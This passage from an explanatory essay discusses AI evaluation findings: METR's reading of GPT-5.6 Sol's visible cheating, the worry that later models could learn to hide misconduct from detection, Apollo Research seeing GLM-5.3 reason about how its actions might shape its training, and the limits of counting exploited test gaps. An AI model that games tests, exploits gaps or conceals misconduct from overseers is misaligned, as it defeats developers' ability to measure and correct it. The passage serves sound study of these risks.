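A fall in detected cheating would therefore be ambiguous. METR found the visibility of GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR might become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. In a related finding, reported by thezvi in *Misaligned!*, Apollo Research found GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reasoning about how its current actions might become training data and change its later behaviour. This happened in only one or two of every thousand runs, and a model can reason about its training without deceiving the people who run it.

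The record can also make the problem look more inevitable than it is. Researchers count the gaps that models exploited, but nobody knows how many gaps there were. If an audit finds 50 exploited gaps, that is most of them if the system had 60, but only 0.001% if it had five million. One exploited gap doesn't prove that every gap will eventually be exploited, and repeated exploits on unusually hard tests don't show how often models exploit gaps in ordinary work. Developers could measure how often models exploit gaps by planting some whose use they can always detect, but the result would apply only to the kinds of gap they had thought to plant.
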